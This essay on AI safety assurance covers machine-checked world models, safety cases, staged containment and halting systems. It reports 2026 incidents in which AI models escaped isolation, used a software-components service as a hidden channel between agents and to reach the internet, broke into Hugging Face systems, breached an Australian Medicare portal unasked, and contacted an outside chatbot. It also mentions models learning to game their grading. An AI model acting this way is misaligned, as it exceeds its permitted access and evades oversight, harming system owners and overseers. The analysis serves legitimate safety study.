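An AI system may be able to do much of the work of building the world model. *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that do not reveal their rules or goals. The system plays a game, writes hypotheses about its rules as short programs, and compares each one with everything it has observed. Before exploring further, it must revise or drop any hypothesis that an observation contradicts. It then translates the surviving rules into Lean, a language for computer-checked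 proofs, and proves theorems about the game.

Some of these theorems state that nobody can win a level within a given budget. To prove this, the system looks for a function V that gives every state w a number, so that

V(w) ≤ cost of the action + V(w′)

for every legal action, where w′ is the next state. V must also be zero or less once the level is won. Adding up these inequalities along any winning sequence shows that the sequence costs at least the value of V at the start. If that value is 19 and the budget is 18, no sequence can win, including those that nobody has tried.

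Pan and colleagues set the budget on two levels just below the true minimum cost of winning. In all six runs, their system proved that winning within budget was impossible under the rules it had learned. Four runs gave the right minimum cost. In the other two, the proofs were valid, but the stated minimum was too high because the learned rules were wrong. When the researchers told the system only that a lower-cost win existed, it revised its rules and proved the right minimum in those runs too.

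Such an error could easily matter. If the true minimum is 19 but faulty rules lead to a valid proof that it is 22, the proof would rule out a budget of 20, even though a player could win with it.

A proof of impossibility carries over to the real game if the model can reproduce every optimal winning sequence step by step, a condition that Pan and colleagues call sufficient cover. Proofs within the model cannot show that this condition holds. For a variant of one small game, the researchers checked a proof against the game's own engine by covering all 52,500 transitions between 7,500 configurations. Nobody could list the possible states of a hospital or a stock market this way.

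Observation can at least expose some errors. When the researchers changed a hidden rule of one game, the learned rules rejected all 4,031 resulting transitions, so a monitor based on them would have detected the change immediately. In another game, the rules accepted between 99.47 and 99.95 percent of valid transitions on screens the system had not seen. At the lower rate, if errors were independent, a run of 100 valid transitions would have a 41 percent chance of including at least one that the rules rejected.

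A game-playing system can learn from its mistakes because losing a game does no harm. For a system with a safety certificate, the equivalent of discovering an easier way to win could be an accident that the proof had ruled out.

### Can a world model be good enough?

In a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson objected that proofs are about symbols, whereas the most serious threats from AI would occur in the physical world. To prove that an AI system will never help anyone create a dangerous virus, for example, researchers would need a detailed model of human biology and accurate data to put into it, and nobody has either.

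Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. A world model has to allow for everything that could happen, but it does not have to predict exactly what will. The model for the insulin pump could allow for any meal up to a certain size instead of predicting what the patient will eat. It could also combine several rival theories and include uncertainties that nobody can assign probabilities to.

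But a designer who overestimates disturbances by too much may be unable to certify any state as safe, as with safety filters. For example, if a world model allowed people to react to advice in any way, no advice could be certified as safe. Guaranteed safe AI therefore looks most promising for systems with a narrow task and a measurable environment, such as the pump. For an agent with open access to the internet, nobody has yet shown how to build a model that covers everything that could happen and is still precise enough to permit useful work.

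### Safety cases and operating environments

Developers who cannot prove that a system is safe can still make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes this definition. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other fields, including the car industry and healthcare, have since adopted them.

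In these fields, engineers first describe the system and its context. They then identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, reduce the risks, and decide what level of risk is acceptable. They keep the safety case up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of use.

Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for advanced AI, which they call alignment safety cases, use too little of the method the name refers to. Researchers typically test a finished model for dangerous abilities and argue that it is safe to release because they found no problem. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and tests are only one step in the argument. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published safety case that gives evidence for its claim of "no risk" of new cyberattacks without an argument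 connecting the two. A reader would expect to find the assumptions about who will use the system and what it can access in that argument.

The comparison with aircraft is partly unfair to AI developers, because the builders of an engine know the altitudes and temperatures it will fly at, while the same general-purpose model may help a pupil with homework and manage a hospital's servers. A developer could write a separate case for each important use, much as researchers suggested separate values for different road conditions in RSS. The developer would then also need evidence that people use the model only for those purposes.

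Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that safety cases are useful and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues accept that a badly made safety case can be "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision. They reply that a proper safety case is meant for collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

### What developers published in 2026

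OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before developers continue any reinforcement-learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

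OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, comes closer to defining operating environments by dividing a model's lifecycle into three stages. The table is based on a summary in a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | Environment | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | isolated computers without internet access | containment and monitoring |
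| Internal use | employees, the internet, company messages and source code | alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | many users, some of them hostile | alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

OpenAI says that alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend, is not yet reliable enough on its own to prevent harm during research. It therefore tests a model's alignment, and how easy the model is to monitor, before employees can use it outside containment. The environment becomes less benign at each stage, while containment becomes weaker because a model needs access to other systems to do useful work. OpenAI also uses programs called classifiers to detect dangerous requests or actions so that it can block them.

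The layers back each other up only if they do not all fail for the same reason. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, the models used an internal service for software components as a message board between agents that were supposed to be separate. They also reached the internet through it, so the same service let them past two barriers. OpenAI now surrounds research models with three layers of containment and has teams of its strongest models search them for holes.

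This breach happened before release, a stage that earlier frameworks covered less fully. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a governance framework to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements. It applies the framework's risk process to released models and, in some cases, to the risk that internal models will get around oversight. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute, a British government body, warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several practices for managing them.

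Earlier in 2026, Anthropic argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safety measures held, and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The strength of such a conditional argument depends on how soon someone would notice that a measure had stopped working.

### Gradual release

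Developers do not expect to find every fault before release. OpenAI (2025) names iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a system in stages and learns from each stage before the next, as one of the foundations of its safety framework. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends a similar approach to policy, in which governments set rules now and strengthen them with experience.

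The release of ChatGPT supports gradual release to some extent, because users quickly found weaknesses that months of evaluation had missed. But gradual release protects people only if failures appear while few people use the system, someone notices them, and developers can correct them before the next stage. Suppose the number of users doubles every two weeks. If someone finds a fault after one week, the developer can fix it before the first doubling. If finding it takes 12 weeks, the system already has 64 times as many users.

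Rare faults may not appear in the early stages. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses has a 1 percent chance of appearing in a trial of 1,000 uses, but would occur about 100 times in ten million uses. Other failures appear only at scale. Forced selling, for example, becomes dangerous only when many firms follow the same rule, so a trial with a single firm would have looked harmless.

Hostile users can also wait until a system is widely available. OpenAI argues that AI currently gives cyber defenders an advantage that may be temporary. If so, a gradual release helps only to the extent that defenders use the time to repair their systems.

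### The Medicare breach and the 35-second halt

In mid-2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal that holds statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Nobody had asked it to break in, but it did so when it could not get the information it was looking for. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, but later reports, including ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), put it in June.

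OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September, in an email to a department's general address. Australian security agencies had not detected it. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing 12 days later. *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the agent had reached aggregate data and file names but no patient records.

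OpenAI can act much faster within its own research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room breaks down, the models stop too. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) notes that the system covers research jobs and that OpenAI has separate arrangements for its public services.

The two delays measure different things, because the 35 seconds begin only after someone or something has decided to stop the model. On 20 September, an agent in training used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the job stopped two and a half hours later. A faster halt would have saved little of that time. OpenAI now stops such a job automatically if monitoring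 detects that a model has reached the internet.

How much a delay matters depends on how much the harm grows in the meantime. The table shows the factor by which a harm grows during each delay. For the Medicare breach, it uses a delay of 54 days, from 18 July to 10 September. If the breach happened in June, the delay was between 72 and 101 days.

| Harm | 35 seconds | 2.5 hours | 54 days |
|---|---|---|---|
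| Does not grow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubles every week | 1.00 | 1.01 | about 210 |
| Doubles every hour | 1.01 | 5.7 | beyond any real limit |
| Doubles every minute | 1.5 | beyond any real limit | beyond any real limit |

As far as anyone knows, the harm from the Medicare breach did not grow. The deputy prime minister said the information was not particularly sensitive, and the government has since made it public. But other intruders could presumably have used the weakness in the portal until officials learned of it. If the agent had stolen passwords and used them to enter further systems, the delay could have made the harm hundreds of times larger, and the right response could have come too late, as it can with an unstable plant.

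Even a very fast halt does not prevent an irreversible action that finishes first, such as the nine-second deletion of PocketOS's database. Halting a model also does not take back messages it has already sent or stop programs it has started on other people's computers.

Other failures also took a long time to come to light. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of the latest cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Transluce, an independent research lab, found further activity on government websites but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that this activity included a crude, unsuccessful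 attempt to hack a Department of Education site.

Once the Australian government knew about the breach, it closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. In November it announced plans for mandatory reporting of AI breaches and a new regulator (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). It also wants significant penalties (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The company caused delays, and emails and texts show that there were delays in Canberra too (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

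### The dispute over society's power to correct

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that the pace of its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume this will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They urge institutional reform and consider the most neglected defence to be societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm.

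Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, sees a high risk that AI will take over within the next three years, Forbes Australia reported from a lecture in Toronto (*'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

Neither position depends on AI progress slowing down. They differ in part over whether serious harm has to pass through slow human institutions. A company may need years to reorganise its work around AI, which delays both the benefits and the harms of ordinary use. But the Medicare agent got into the portal even though no Australian office had adopted it. The incident shows that some harms can occur without institutions adopting the AI. It doesn't show that such harms can grow into a takeover, because the agent reached a weakly protected site and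 read data of little importance.

They also differ over whether failures will remain visible. Resilience works best when people can see what went wrong and repair it. If models learn to game their grading, training may remove only the failures that graders notice. Reported incidents could then become rarer even if the danger has not fallen. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's internal monitoring caught the September incident within minutes, but the Australian government learned of the breach only because OpenAI told it.

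It is also uncertain whether recoverable failures will come first and lead to effective changes. OpenAI called the July breach a "warning shot", then tightened its containment and paused some training. This is some evidence that institutions can learn, although the changes did not prevent the September incident. Christiano's concern depends more on whether people could still correct an AI system that was actively trying to stop them. The known incidents provide little evidence about that, because people kept control throughout.

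Resilience is useful on either view. Secure websites and independent backups slow the spread of harm and make more of it reversible, which gives people more time to respond. The disagreement is about whether these measures would be enough against a capable system that adapts to them.

Researchers could measure part of this by comparing independent searches for failures. Suppose a developer's review finds 20 incidents, an outside group finds 10, and five are on both lists. The developer has found half of the outside group's incidents, which suggests it has found about half of all incidents, for a total of about 40. The true total would be higher if both searches tended to find the same obvious cases, and neither list would include incidents that an AI system had hidden.
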